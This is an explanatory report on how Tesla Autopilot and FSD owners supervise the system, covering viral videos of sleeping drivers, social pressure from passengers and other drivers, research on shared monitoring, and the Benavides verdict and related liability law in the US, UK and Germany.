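Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the videos in a letter to the transportation secretary on 9 September 2026 and called for action by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he asked whether the videos pointed to a systemic problem with Tesla's driver monitoring, what Tesla had told the agency about how often drivers disengage, and what findings would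 justify a recall. He asked for answers by 30 September. He also objected to a message that Tesla had reportedly shown to drowsy drivers, encouraging them to "stay focused with FSD".

### Whether posting causes misuse

The videos have three possible explanations. Posting may reward misuse, so drivers look away to get the clip. It may spread misuse to viewers, who come to see it as common or admired. Or it may only show what drivers were doing anyway.

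The prospect of an audience could explain clips that take some preparation, such as gaming with a controller all the way to a destination. But the audience can be small. A TikTok video of a driver napping with his feet up, described in InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla*, had about 1,100 views. Drivers who want attention can also pretend to be asleep, which would make their clips misleading about how people drive. And many drivers who fall asleep have nothing to gain from an audience. Police in Ottawa charged a Tesla driver C$490 for sleeping at the wheel in November 2026, and Canadian police had caught others throughout the year, according to Fadilpasic's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (2026).

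The idea that posting spreads misuse dates back to at least 2019, when Senator Edward Markey said at a hearing that somebody would die because drivers could find ways around Autopilot's safeguards on YouTube, as Claims Journal (2019) reported. He was mainly concerned that people learn methods from videos. A clip could also change norms without teaching viewers how to do anything. The owner who spoke of a fallen taboo seems to describe such a change, but he credited it to the car's improvement, not to anything he had watched.

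The growing number of cars accounts for some of the increase. FSD subscriptions rose by about two-thirds in a year, so even if the share of owners who sleep at the wheel had stayed the same, the number of sleeping drivers would have risen by as much, and the number of clips probably would have too. Comparing the 17 videos from 2026 with the 26 from all earlier years may also overstate the increase, because recent posts are easier for reporters to find and owners may have deleted old ones. The 43 videos are far too few to estimate a rate of misuse across well over a million subscriptions.

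Tesla's monitoring records would help show whether posting clips encourages misuse or only makes it visible. If posting only makes misuse visible, attention warnings per thousand miles should stay level as the number of clips grows. The comparison would need cars with the same monitoring software, because Tesla tightened its camera checks during 2026 and stricter checks give more warnings for the same behaviour. If having an audience encourages misuse, owners should be less attentive on drives they film than on their other drives, and even less attentive after a clip does well.

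To find out whether misuse spreads, researchers would need to study people who watch the clips but never post. They could show some owners videos of a driver looking at a phone and others the same drive with an attentive driver, then record where both groups look while driving over the next few weeks. The car would have to perform identically in both videos, or the owners might be reacting to how well the system drives instead of what the driver does. Few ethics boards would let researchers encourage distraction on public roads, so researchers might have to use a simulator, or test the opposite message by telling owners truthfully how many others keep watching the road.

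On the evidence so far, greater visibility probably explains part of what people are seeing. The rewards of posting could plausibly explain the behavior of the minority of drivers who stage their clips. The idea that posting spreads misuse has the least direct evidence, but if true it would matter most for safety, because far more people watch the clips than post them.

### Owners who object

Other owners and enthusiasts criticize drivers who film themselves not supervising the system, sometimes harshly. In 2019 the owners' site Drive Tesla ran the headline "Don't be like this idiot and film yourself sleeping in your Model X". Under the Electrek article, one reader asked whether drivers who trust FSD enough to film themselves ignoring it would step in even if they were watching the road, and 21 people liked the comment.

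Many of the critics want to protect the technology as well as other road users. CleanTechnica's *You (Yes, YOU!) Can Fall Asleep While Using ADAS* (2022) complained that regulators might punish responsible users because of "a few morons". Teslarati, a Tesla-focused site, warned that such incidents could set automated driving back by years. Owners who want to keep their features have a reason to police each other besides their own risk of crashing.

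CleanTechnica also claimed that the "vast, vast majority" of users behave responsibly. If owners believe it, this may discourage misuse more than the insults do, because it combines disapproval with the message that misuse is rare. Complaining that Tesla drivers are always asleep also expresses disapproval, but it suggests that everyone does it.

Research on drivers' phone use gives some reason to doubt that rebukes affect the worst offenders. The review *Unpicking 'safety' and 'legality' in deterring phone-use by drivers* reports that drivers who said they never used a phone at the wheel felt guiltier at the thought of it than those who did. Some phone users also compared themselves with drivers who used their phones more recklessly. Similarly, an owner who reads messages with FSD on may see a video of someone asleep at the wheel, agree with the angry comments, and still feel like a careful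 driver.

Rebukes may also change what owners post more than how they drive. If shame only stops people from filming themselves, the clips will become rarer, but just as many drivers will fall asleep at the wheel.

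## How passengers and other road users change supervision

Passengers, pedestrians and the driver behind, unlike online critics, react during the drive, when the owner can still brake, accelerate or switch the system off. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Nordhoff and De Winter found that some Tesla owners did these things for the sake of other people, even when they thought the car was driving safely.

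### A model with three parties

Disengagement means that the driver switches the system off during a drive or the system switches itself off. Earlier models of automated driving had two main actors, the driver and the automation. Nordhoff and De Winter treat these two as equals because either can initiate disengagement, and they add passengers and other road users as a third party.

The automation's side of the model consists of sensor readings. The car checks for hands on the wheel, compares its speed with a limit, and detects when snow has covered a camera. If a reading is bad enough, the system warns the driver or shuts off. The driver similarly checks the system by comparing how well it is likely to handle the next manoeuvre with how well they would handle it themselves.

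The driver also guesses how other people feel about the car's behaviour, using what psychologists call theory of mind. An owner who is sure the car will get round a bend might still take over because a passenger has gone quiet. The driver may even act before anyone has reacted. One owner switched FSD Beta off when she saw a woman and a dog at a street corner. She thought the car probably wouldn't hit them but might turn so clumsily that the woman would think badly of her driving.

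Drivers therefore do not always disengage the system because they expect a crash. Most earlier research relied on vehicle data, which would show that the owner took over but not that she feared looking foolish.

The model is based on interviews with 103 Autopilot users, 82% of whom also had FSD Beta, as Tesla then called FSD. A companion paper, *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), describes the same group. The interviews took place on Zoom between February and June 2022 and lasted 78 minutes on average. Of the participants, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. They came from Tesla forums and social media, so most were probably enthusiasts. Tesla had also picked FSD Beta users partly for their high scores on its measure of safe driving.

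For the model, Nordhoff and De Winter analysed the answers to two questions: whether and why owners disengaged the systems, and when the systems disengaged themselves. Neither question mentioned other people, yet owners brought up their spouses and the drivers behind them, which suggests that the pressure mattered to them. But the paper doesn't give the number of owners who named each reason, only a minimum of five mentions, so it can't show what share of disengagements had social causes.

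The software has also changed greatly since 2022. One owner that year counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a current system that drives all the way to a chosen destination, though it may still hesitate. Jerky steering and long pauses are probably much rarer now, but owners presumably still care what a spouse or stranger thinks of the car's driving.

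### Passengers who object

Several owners could not use FSD Beta with their wives in the car. One wife disliked the beeping and alarms, and would not put up with the system even if her husband kept taking over. Another objected to jerky movements that came without warning, and wouldn't use the system when she drove either. A third told her husband to get the divorce papers if he used it with her in the car again. He seemed to see her point, because he counted three times when the car would have caused an accident if he hadn't been paying full attention.

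Children were another reason to leave the system off. One owner's wife had ruled out using "that thing" with the kids in the car, and the owner knew others who wouldn't use Autopilot with their children aboard.

Passengers have good reason to be more nervous than drivers. They can't steer or brake, and they may not know whether the driver has noticed a problem. If the car heads for a kerb, for example, a passenger may not know that the driver has a foot over the brake and is ready to stop.

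Passengers also hear the car's warnings, often without knowing what set them off. One interview participant in *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins* (2026) pointed out that the alerts go to everyone in the car. Passengers may take a fatigue alarm to mean that the driver is distracted, worn out or unskilled. An owner who finds this humiliating might watch the road more closely to avoid setting off the alarm, or stop using the system that triggers it.

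Nordhoff and De Winter list passenger discomfort under both Autopilot and FSD Beta, but embarrassment and the fear of angering other drivers only under FSD Beta. The difference probably arose because FSD Beta drove on city streets, where it had to take turns with other drivers and pass close to pedestrians.

### Looking like a bad driver

Other road users usually can't tell that a system is steering, so they are likely to blame the person at the wheel for whatever the car does. One owner's car would signal an unnecessary lane change, leading another driver to make room needlessly. The owner felt like "the worst driver on the road" and wanted a bumper sticker blaming a student driver. Another owner, whose car had jerked into the next lane for no reason, imagined people asking whether he was drunk or texting. A third said the car would stop for someone and then start moving again while that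 person was still thanking the driver.

Some owners switched off only the feature that embarrassed them. One sometimes disabled automatic lane changes because the car would move back into its lane and then pull out again five seconds later to pass another vehicle. This seems a sensible compromise, since it avoided some pointless manoeuvres and kept the rest of the assistance.

But embarrassment depends on what other people can see, such as a clumsy turn, and usually nobody sees a driver stop watching an empty highway. One owner in the companion paper had nodded off on long, deserted stretches and described feeling a little embarrassed, but only about telling people. An owner may therefore correct the car's embarrassing driving in town without supervising it any better elsewhere.

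### The driver behind

One owner called other drivers' anger their biggest issue with FSD Beta, and was nervous whenever anyone followed closely. Another rarely intervened unless someone behind was pushing. A third, who claimed to be "a very courteous driver", said they mostly disengaged because of how they thought the car would make other drivers feel.

FSD Beta often annoyed people by being slow. At four-way stops, it paused when it was clearly its turn and then crept across. One owner described other drivers raising both hands as the car went by. It also tended to stop completely before roundabouts.

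Tesla's FSD Beta used to roll slowly through some stop signs, which is illegal but common, until NHTSA intervened and Tesla made it stop fully. After the change, one owner was under pressure from other traffic to drive less lawfully than the system did. The owner said that almost everyone rolls through when the intersection is clear, and used FSD Beta less because the car held up traffic.

Owners also felt pressure to follow the car ahead as closely as other drivers did. In a long line of cars only about four feet apart, one owner would turn Autopilot off, move up until the gap matched the others, and turn it back on.

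Fear of the driver behind is partly fear of a collision. One owner's car braked from 80 miles per hour to about 40 on an interstate for no visible reason, and another car almost hit it. The owner stopped using the system for about a month. Another owner reacted to phantom braking by using the system only when nobody else was around. This fear is hard to separate from social pressure, because a driver who follows too closely is more likely both to honk and to hit the car.

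### What owners do under pressure

Ideally, an owner under pressure would watch more closely, and some probably do. The answers contain little direct evidence of this, but the questions were about disengagement, so an owner who only sat up and checked the mirror had no reason to mention it.

Many owners took over early. As in the railroad-crossing example, this is usually safe but leaves the owner unsure whether the car would have handled the situation. After one such takeover, the passenger agreed that the car would have made the turn but said it looked scary. A hurried takeover can be dangerous if the owner brakes or swerves in front of someone.

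Families were probably right to leave the system off in 2022, given how often owners had to take over from FSD Beta. The case for leaving it off is weaker if a system works well on highways. Nordhoff and De Winter warn that automation may not deliver its expected safety benefits if other people are uncomfortable with it. They also say it is unclear whether disengaging raises or lowers the risk of a crash, so nobody knows how much safety, if any, these families gave up.

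Some owners experimented when nobody would mind. The owner who had seen drivers raise their hands took FSD Beta out at 6:30 on a Sunday morning to see how it drove without people around. The courteous driver used an app that picked at random from a couple of hundred addresses in town, and drove between them in the evening looking for mistakes to correct. Solo practice spares passengers the risk and teaches the owner where the system fails. But it also adds unnecessary trips with an unreliable system, and no passenger is there to notice what the driver misses.

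Pressing the accelerator is the response most likely to do harm. In these cars, touching the brake switched the system off, but owners could press the accelerator to speed the car up while the system kept steering. They did this at four-way stops, roundabouts and left turns. Often the way was clear and the car was just slow. However, the car may be waiting for a cyclist the driver hasn't seen, and pressing the accelerator overrides that pause too.

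Some owners kept their right foot over the accelerator instead of the brake for much of the drive, mainly because they expected phantom braking. This helps protect them from being hit by the car behind, but makes them slower to brake for someone in front.

### A hesitation at an intersection

Suppose an owner using FSD is at a stop sign, waiting to cross a road where traffic moves at 20 metres a second (45 miles per hour). The car needs 4 seconds to cross. The nearest approaching vehicle is 120 metres away and will arrive in 6 seconds, so if the car leaves now, it will clear the road with 2 seconds to spare.

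The car hesitates. Two seconds later, a driver pulls up close behind and honks. The approaching vehicle is now 80 metres away and will arrive in 4 seconds, exactly the time the car needs to cross.

The owner could wait, press the accelerator or take over. Waiting is safe only if the car stays still. One interviewed owner sat through a good gap in traffic with a foot over the brake, and the car then suddenly tried to go as three vehicles approached. Pressing the accelerator would satisfy the driver behind, but the car no longer has time to cross safely, and the owner's foot would be away from the brake if anything went wrong.

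The best choice is to take over by pressing the brake, hold the car still, and cross manually at the next gap, but this keeps the driver behind waiting. One interviewed owner similarly switched the system off at certain large intersections, drove through the difficult part and switched it on again.

The honk is a bad cue for when to go because people honk at a driver who has just missed a chance, so the pressure is strongest when the gap has already shrunk. If the owner had checked both ways and pressed the accelerator at once, the car would have had the full 6 seconds. An owner who knows that the car is slow at this intersection can avoid the problem by taking over before the stop sign.

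### Whether a passenger is a second monitor

A passenger sometimes notices what both the driver and the car have missed. One owner showed the interviewer a video of a drive during which their fiancé pointed out an object in the road. The owner hadn't seen it and it didn't appear on the car's display, but they took over in time to avoid it. Passengers can also distract the driver. Another owner was talking to a companion on a familiar road, looked up, and saw a large block of Styrofoam ahead. The car didn't react either, and they ran over it.

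Experiments on shared monitoring give little reason to count on a second person. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether a second crew member reduces the errors people make when they rely on automation. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs on a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed buttons as the aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone.

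An automated aid signaled when the students should act. It was usually right, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always correct. In the pairs, the pilot worked the controls, while the co-pilot helped monitor and had multiplication problems to solve.

Skitka counted two kinds of error. An omission error is missing an event because the aid didn't announce it, much as a driver might overlook a stopped truck because the car hasn't slowed down. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid when the other instruments contradict it. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible 6. A second crew member made no significant difference to either. Teaching students about both kinds of error beforehand reduced commission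 errors to 2.59, from 3.84 with normal training, but did not reduce omission errors.

The omission errors came from relying on the aid rather than from the difficulty of the task. In a related experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

Two partners watching independently should have done much better than one. If each person misses 1.85 events out of 6, or about 31%, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or about 0.6 events out of 6. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a gain of this size, but not necessarily a small one. Doing arithmetic may have kept the co-pilots from watching full-time, but passengers have other things to do too.

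The partners may also have relied on each other. Psychologists call the tendency to make less effort on a shared task social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only their team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

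Passengers usually haven't been asked to monitor anything, and they may not know what the system can do. But unlike the students, who risked nothing, passengers can be hurt in a crash, and fear may be a good reason to watch. The passengers who would make the best second monitors may be the ones who least want the system on.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how passengers affect supervision in Level 2 cars. The closest recent work concerns Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road. In *Two For The Road* (2025), Large, Harvey and others put 17 pairs of friends, partners or colleagues in a driving simulator for three motorway trips. Drivers could do whatever they thought acceptable but had to take back control in time to leave at the right exit.

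Some passengers helped find the route and kept the driver alert. Some objected when the driver suggested a nap, though one told the driver to go ahead. Pairs also played games, and on the first trip 5 of the 17 drivers missed their exit, three of them without asking for control. One pair missed their exit even though they glanced at the road between chess moves. Nobody made the trips alone for comparison, so the drivers might have missed their exits without a passenger too. Over half of the drivers thought their passenger had little or no effect on what they did.

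In ordinary cars, passengers often stop talking when the driver approaches a complex junction, according to earlier research that Large and colleagues review. Someone on the phone with the driver can't see the junction, so they keep talking. Passengers in a Level 2 car may also keep talking, because the driver doesn't look busy even though they may be about to take over.

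## Who is held responsible for a crash: the law, the public and drivers' beliefs

After a serious crash, police, prosecutors, insurers and sometimes a jury decide who is responsible. Most owners never go through this, but many have some idea of what would happen if they did. That idea may come from the car's warnings, the news or guesswork, and it may not match what courts do.

### The driver's duties in American law

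State law governs most crashes in the United States. The details vary, but all states start from much the same rule, that the person at the wheel of a Level 2 car is its driver and owes other people reasonable care. Someone hurt in a crash can sue the driver for negligence, and must show that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

A driver who switches on Autopilot still has a duty of reasonable care, which includes supervising the system. A driver who hits a stopped truck while reading a message can therefore be negligent even if the car was doing all the steering and braking. The driver's insurer usually pays the damages, up to the policy limit.

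Responsibility is harder to assign when a driver was watching properly but the car swerved with only a second to react. A jury could find that no reasonable driver would have done better. Mukherjee and colleagues cite the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, who call this kind of supervision an "awkward middle" because neither negligence nor product liability law offers a settled way to divide responsibility between the driver and the computer. They also cite Rachum-Twaig and Perl's proposal for a new legal role of "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the system had supplied adequate alerts and information. Under such a rule, a driver might escape liability for a failure that came without warning, which a Level 2 driver is currently expected to handle.

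Drivers can also face criminal charges, although the most serious ones usually require more than ordinary carelessness. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first American felony case over a fatal crash involving a widely sold Level 2 system. Tesla faced no criminal charge. Riad pleaded no contest, so no jury had to decide whether relying on Autopilot made his driving less blameworthy, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation.

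### When the manufacturer is liable too

A driver's negligence does not rule out a claim against the carmaker. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe damages for harm caused by a defective product or inadequate warnings.

Florida courts use two tests to decide whether a product is defective. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business lobby and three other trade groups filed in support of Tesla, describes both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary buyers expect when used as intended or in another way the company could have foreseen. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Both tests apply the technical knowledge available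 when the company made the car, so a jury should not judge a 2019 car by what was possible in 2026.

A driver could satisfy a Level 2 system that checks only for a hand on the wheel by keeping one there while reading a phone. If the car crashed, a jury applying the consumer-expectations test would ask whether ordinary buyers expect such a car to detect the distraction. Under the risk-utility test, it would ask whether a camera aimed at the driver's face would have prevented enough crashes to justify its cost and drawbacks. The driver's misuse does not automatically protect the manufacturer, because a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will break the rules.

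For years, Tesla's liability for Autopilot crashes was mostly theoretical because the company kept winning or settling cases. According to a faculty post from Marquette University Law School, a California jury cleared Tesla in 2023 in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, which involved a driver who had been drinking.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, where Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing. The crash killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla.

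Before the trial, Tesla argued that McGee was to blame and asked the judge to decide the case in its favour. The judge let the family's main defect claims go to a jury. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million and that Tesla refused.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the family's loss at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed only its 33% share of these compensatory damages, but it owed all of the $200 million that the jury added in punitive damages.

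| | Benavides family | Dillon Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensatory damages | $59.0 million | $70.0 million | $129.0 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.0 million |
| Owed by Tesla | | | $242.6 million |

A jury found the driver twice as responsible as Tesla but still ordered Tesla to pay nearly $250 million. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

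The plaintiffs said the car lacked geofencing, which restricts where drivers can use Autopilot; a camera to check that the driver was watching; and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber argues in its brief that none of these was customary or widely available in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused more phantom braking. It also argues that no car then on sale would have saved McGee from his own recklessness, because he was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

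The point about phantom braking is fair, since many owners already complained about it. The point about custom is weaker, because GM had sold Super Cruise with both geofencing and a driver-facing camera since 2017, though in only one Cadillac model. Super Cruise is little evidence of what ordinary buyers expected from a Tesla, but it suggests that an alternative design was practical.

The driver's use of the accelerator is the most difficult fact for the plaintiffs, and it matters in other cases too. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas had pressed the pedal all the way down before the car crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that this overrode Autopilot. Some of the owners whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed pressed the accelerator to avoid annoying the driver behind.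 If an owner does so just before a crash, the manufacturer has a good argument that the driver caused it, although that argument only partly worked for Tesla in Florida.

### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. It argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

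Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. In one, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, so a limit based on that share would reduce the award to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. A limit based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages would not reduce the award, which is only about 1.6 times that amount.

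In another brief, described in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects to any punitive damages, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This seems to confuse Tesla's share of responsibility for the crash with how badly it behaved, which is what punitive damages depend on. A company could be responsible for a third of a crash and still have acted with reckless disregard for life. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, does address the company's conduct, and the Chamber supports it by saying that the car met every industry standard of its day.

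The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending after the July filings, and the court appears not to have ruled since. Florida's legislature could also change the rules for future crashes. A bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could bring it back, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026).

### Settlements and other rulings

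Tesla has settled other cases since the verdict. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023 with Autopilot on (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The crash killed the driver and badly hurt his brother, who was in the passenger seat. In June Tesla had settled a case over a pedestrian killed by a car using FSD, according to IT之家 (2026), another Chinese technology site. The site puts total claims against Tesla over Autopilot and FSD at up to $14.5 billion.

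The terms of the fire-truck settlement are confidential. Settlements like this compensate victims sooner, but they leave other owners with little idea of how a jury would have divided the blame. Benavides remains the main guide, but it is a single verdict about a crash in which the victims were bystanders.

A jury might be less generous to a driver who sues over their own injuries, and the law can be harsher too. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred people from recovering damages if they were more than half at fault. If McGee had been hurt in a similar crash under that rule and found 67% responsible, he would have recovered nothing from Tesla.

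Tesla has had more success against buyers who want their money back. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group over the company's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The case concerns what customers thought they were buying and does not directly affect who pays after a crash.

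### The United Kingdom and Germany

In the United Kingdom, a driver using driver assistance "remains fully responsible for the driving", according to *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), a study by the polling company Ipsos for the Department for Transport. A British driver who causes a death while texting with BlueCruise on can face the same charges as if they had been steering by hand.

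Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when a car that the government has authorised as self-driving is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for how it drives. Level 2 cars are outside this scheme. The Act will also restrict marketing that could make drivers think an unauthorised car can drive itself. Most of the Act was not yet in force when Ipsos reported in March 2026.

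German law makes it easier for victims to get compensation. With few exceptions, a vehicle's registered keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody drove carelessly. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Since 2017 the law has also let drivers turn their attention away from the road while using certain more advanced systems, but not while using Level 2 systems.

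An injured pedestrian in Germany therefore doesn't have to prove a failure by the driver, such as looking at a phone, while an American pedestrian suing the driver usually does. In all three countries, Level 2 drivers are expected to supervise the system and can be punished if they don't.

### How the public assigns blame

The jurors, friends and relatives who judge an owner after a crash are all members of the public. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested how people divide the blame.

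In the study, 250 people each read one of five short descriptions of a crash, with 50 people per version. In every version, the car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and signalled the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. The versions differed in what the driver was paying attention to. One driver was watching the road, two had chosen to do something else (look for a podcast or read news articles), and two had drifted into thoughts about dinner or a holiday. Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control, then the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer, all on 100-point scales.

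People mainly blamed the driver. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than the attentive driver, but this estimate is uncertain (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 21.5).

The participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower on awareness, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to take control. But when they rated a driver as less able, they did not blame the driver less or the manufacturer more. They also did not clearly distinguish between a driver who had turned to a distraction and one whose mind had wandered.

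That last result is surprising, because people usually judge deliberate acts more harshly. The experiment may have had too few people per version to settle the question, since the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 10 points. The test of whether the length of the distraction mattered may also have been weak, because in the published summary of the long daydream, the driver stopped paying attention "for a few seconds", the same as in the short one.

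The finding that people mainly blame the driver is better supported, since other researchers have found it too. In experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people judged crashes in which a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to step in. When only one made a mistake, people mostly blamed the one that made it. When both made the same mistake, people blamed the human more than the machine, as Beckers and colleagues also note. Most Level 2 crashes are of this second kind, because the system fails and the driver then fails to correct it.

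A much larger experiment deals with cars that need no supervision. For *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,200 people in South Korea. The team registered its plan publicly in December 2025, a week after the study's listed start date. Participants judged six nighttime traffic accidents, dividing fault between the two parties, setting damages for pain and suffering, and saying how confident they were. The defendant's car had a human driver in some cases and was fully autonomous in others.

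Most participants acted as mock judges and saw the accidents described in legal terms. After registering the plan, the researchers added 2,000 participants who saw the same accidents described in everyday language. This let them check whether talk of courts and negligence changes how people assign blame. They finished collecting data in March 2026 but seem not to have published results yet. The results will show whether people judge an autonomous car more harshly than a human driver, not how they divide blame between a Level 2 system and the person supervising it.

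Tesla's 33% in Florida looks like more than participants in the vignette experiment would have given it, but the two can't be compared directly because the jury's percentages had to add up to 100, while participants rated each party separately. The jurors also heard detailed arguments about cameras, geofencing and braking, whereas participants read a few sentences that described the driver's behaviour but not the manufacturer's choices. Participants whose comments mentioned shortcomings in the manufacturer's work blamed it more and the driver less. It seems plausible that people would blame manufacturers more often if they knew more about how the systems were designed.

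### Whether blaming the driver is fair

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

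The related term "culpability gap" usually describes harm for which nobody clearly deserves blame, as when the driver could not have reacted in time and no engineer did anything obviously wrong. Beckers and colleagues use it for a mismatch between what Level 2 systems require of drivers and what people can reasonably be expected to do. They see this gap in how the public fully blames drivers while accepting that those drivers were less able to prevent the crash. They argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome.

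An obvious reply is that a driver who chose to look away deserves the blame. McGee could not have avoided the crash once he was bending down for his phone, but he didn't have to bend down. People don't excuse a drunk driver's slow reactions, because the driver caused them by drinking. In the same way, a driver who decides to read the news has given up the ability to take over and can't use that as an excuse.

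This reply is convincing when the driver was using a phone or reading a news article. It is less convincing for a driver whose mind wanders after an hour of watching a car drive itself well, because few people can prevent that by trying harder. It fails for a driver who was watching the road but had too little time to react. The participants mainly blamed that driver too, even though the driver was described as "paying full attention to the vehicle and the road".

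A manufacturer can be at fault even when the driver is also to blame. If a company can predict that thousands of drivers will look at their phones and could cheaply make this harder, it bears some responsibility for the crashes that follow. The Florida jury reached much the same conclusion when it held McGee mostly responsible but still found against Tesla.

### What drivers believe

One FSD user interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues, a 39-year-old chief executive, thought that only drivers would be liable: "No government, no company, no nothing else will be liable." The executive also wondered why people need a licence to drive a car but not to teach an AI to drive one.

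The interview took place in 2024, before the Benavides verdict, when no jury had held Tesla liable for a death involving Autopilot. The statement was close to the truth about what a driver could expect at the time, but it overstated the law, which already allowed claims against manufacturers. It also left out the driver's insurer, which would normally pay at least part of any damages. Still, an owner who believes the statement has no reason to count on Tesla to share the blame. The statement is one person's view, and the study did not measure how many of the other 16 agreed.

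In March 2025, Moss and colleagues surveyed 2,186 members of the British public aged 16 to 75, using an online panel weighted to match the population. They asked, among other things, how much legal responsibility the person in the driver's seat has when a named system is on, and how attentive that person needs to be.

| System | Driver has full legal responsibility | Driver has partial, shared or no responsibility | Don't know who is responsible | Driver must pay full attention |
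|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 45% | 32% | 23% | 33% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 47% | 31% | 22% | 36% |
| Autopilot | 45% | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| Super Cruise | 42% | 25% | 34% | 34% |
| BlueCruise | 38% | 22% | 40% | 27% |

Fewer than half gave the driver full responsibility for any of the systems. Only 7% thought a driver using Full Self-Driving had no responsibility, and 2% or 3% thought so for the other systems. Most of those who answered incorrectly believed that the driver had some responsibility or shared it.

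Their answers were more accurate when the survey described a collision. In the scenario, someone using BlueCruise on a motorway looks down to answer an urgent text. A coach ahead brakes unexpectedly, and the car slows slightly but bumps into it. Asked who was primarily responsible, 64% said the person in the car, 7% the manufacturer and 5% the coach driver, while 23% didn't know. When the survey repeated the scenario with Autopilot, the figures were 66%, 9%, 5% and 19%.

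Two features of the scenario made it easier to blame the driver. Respondents had to say only who was primarily responsible, so those who thought the driver and the manufacturer shared responsibility could still name the driver. The driver was also plainly doing something wrong. A collision in which the driver had been watching the road would have shown more about how people understand the law, and might have divided respondents more evenly.

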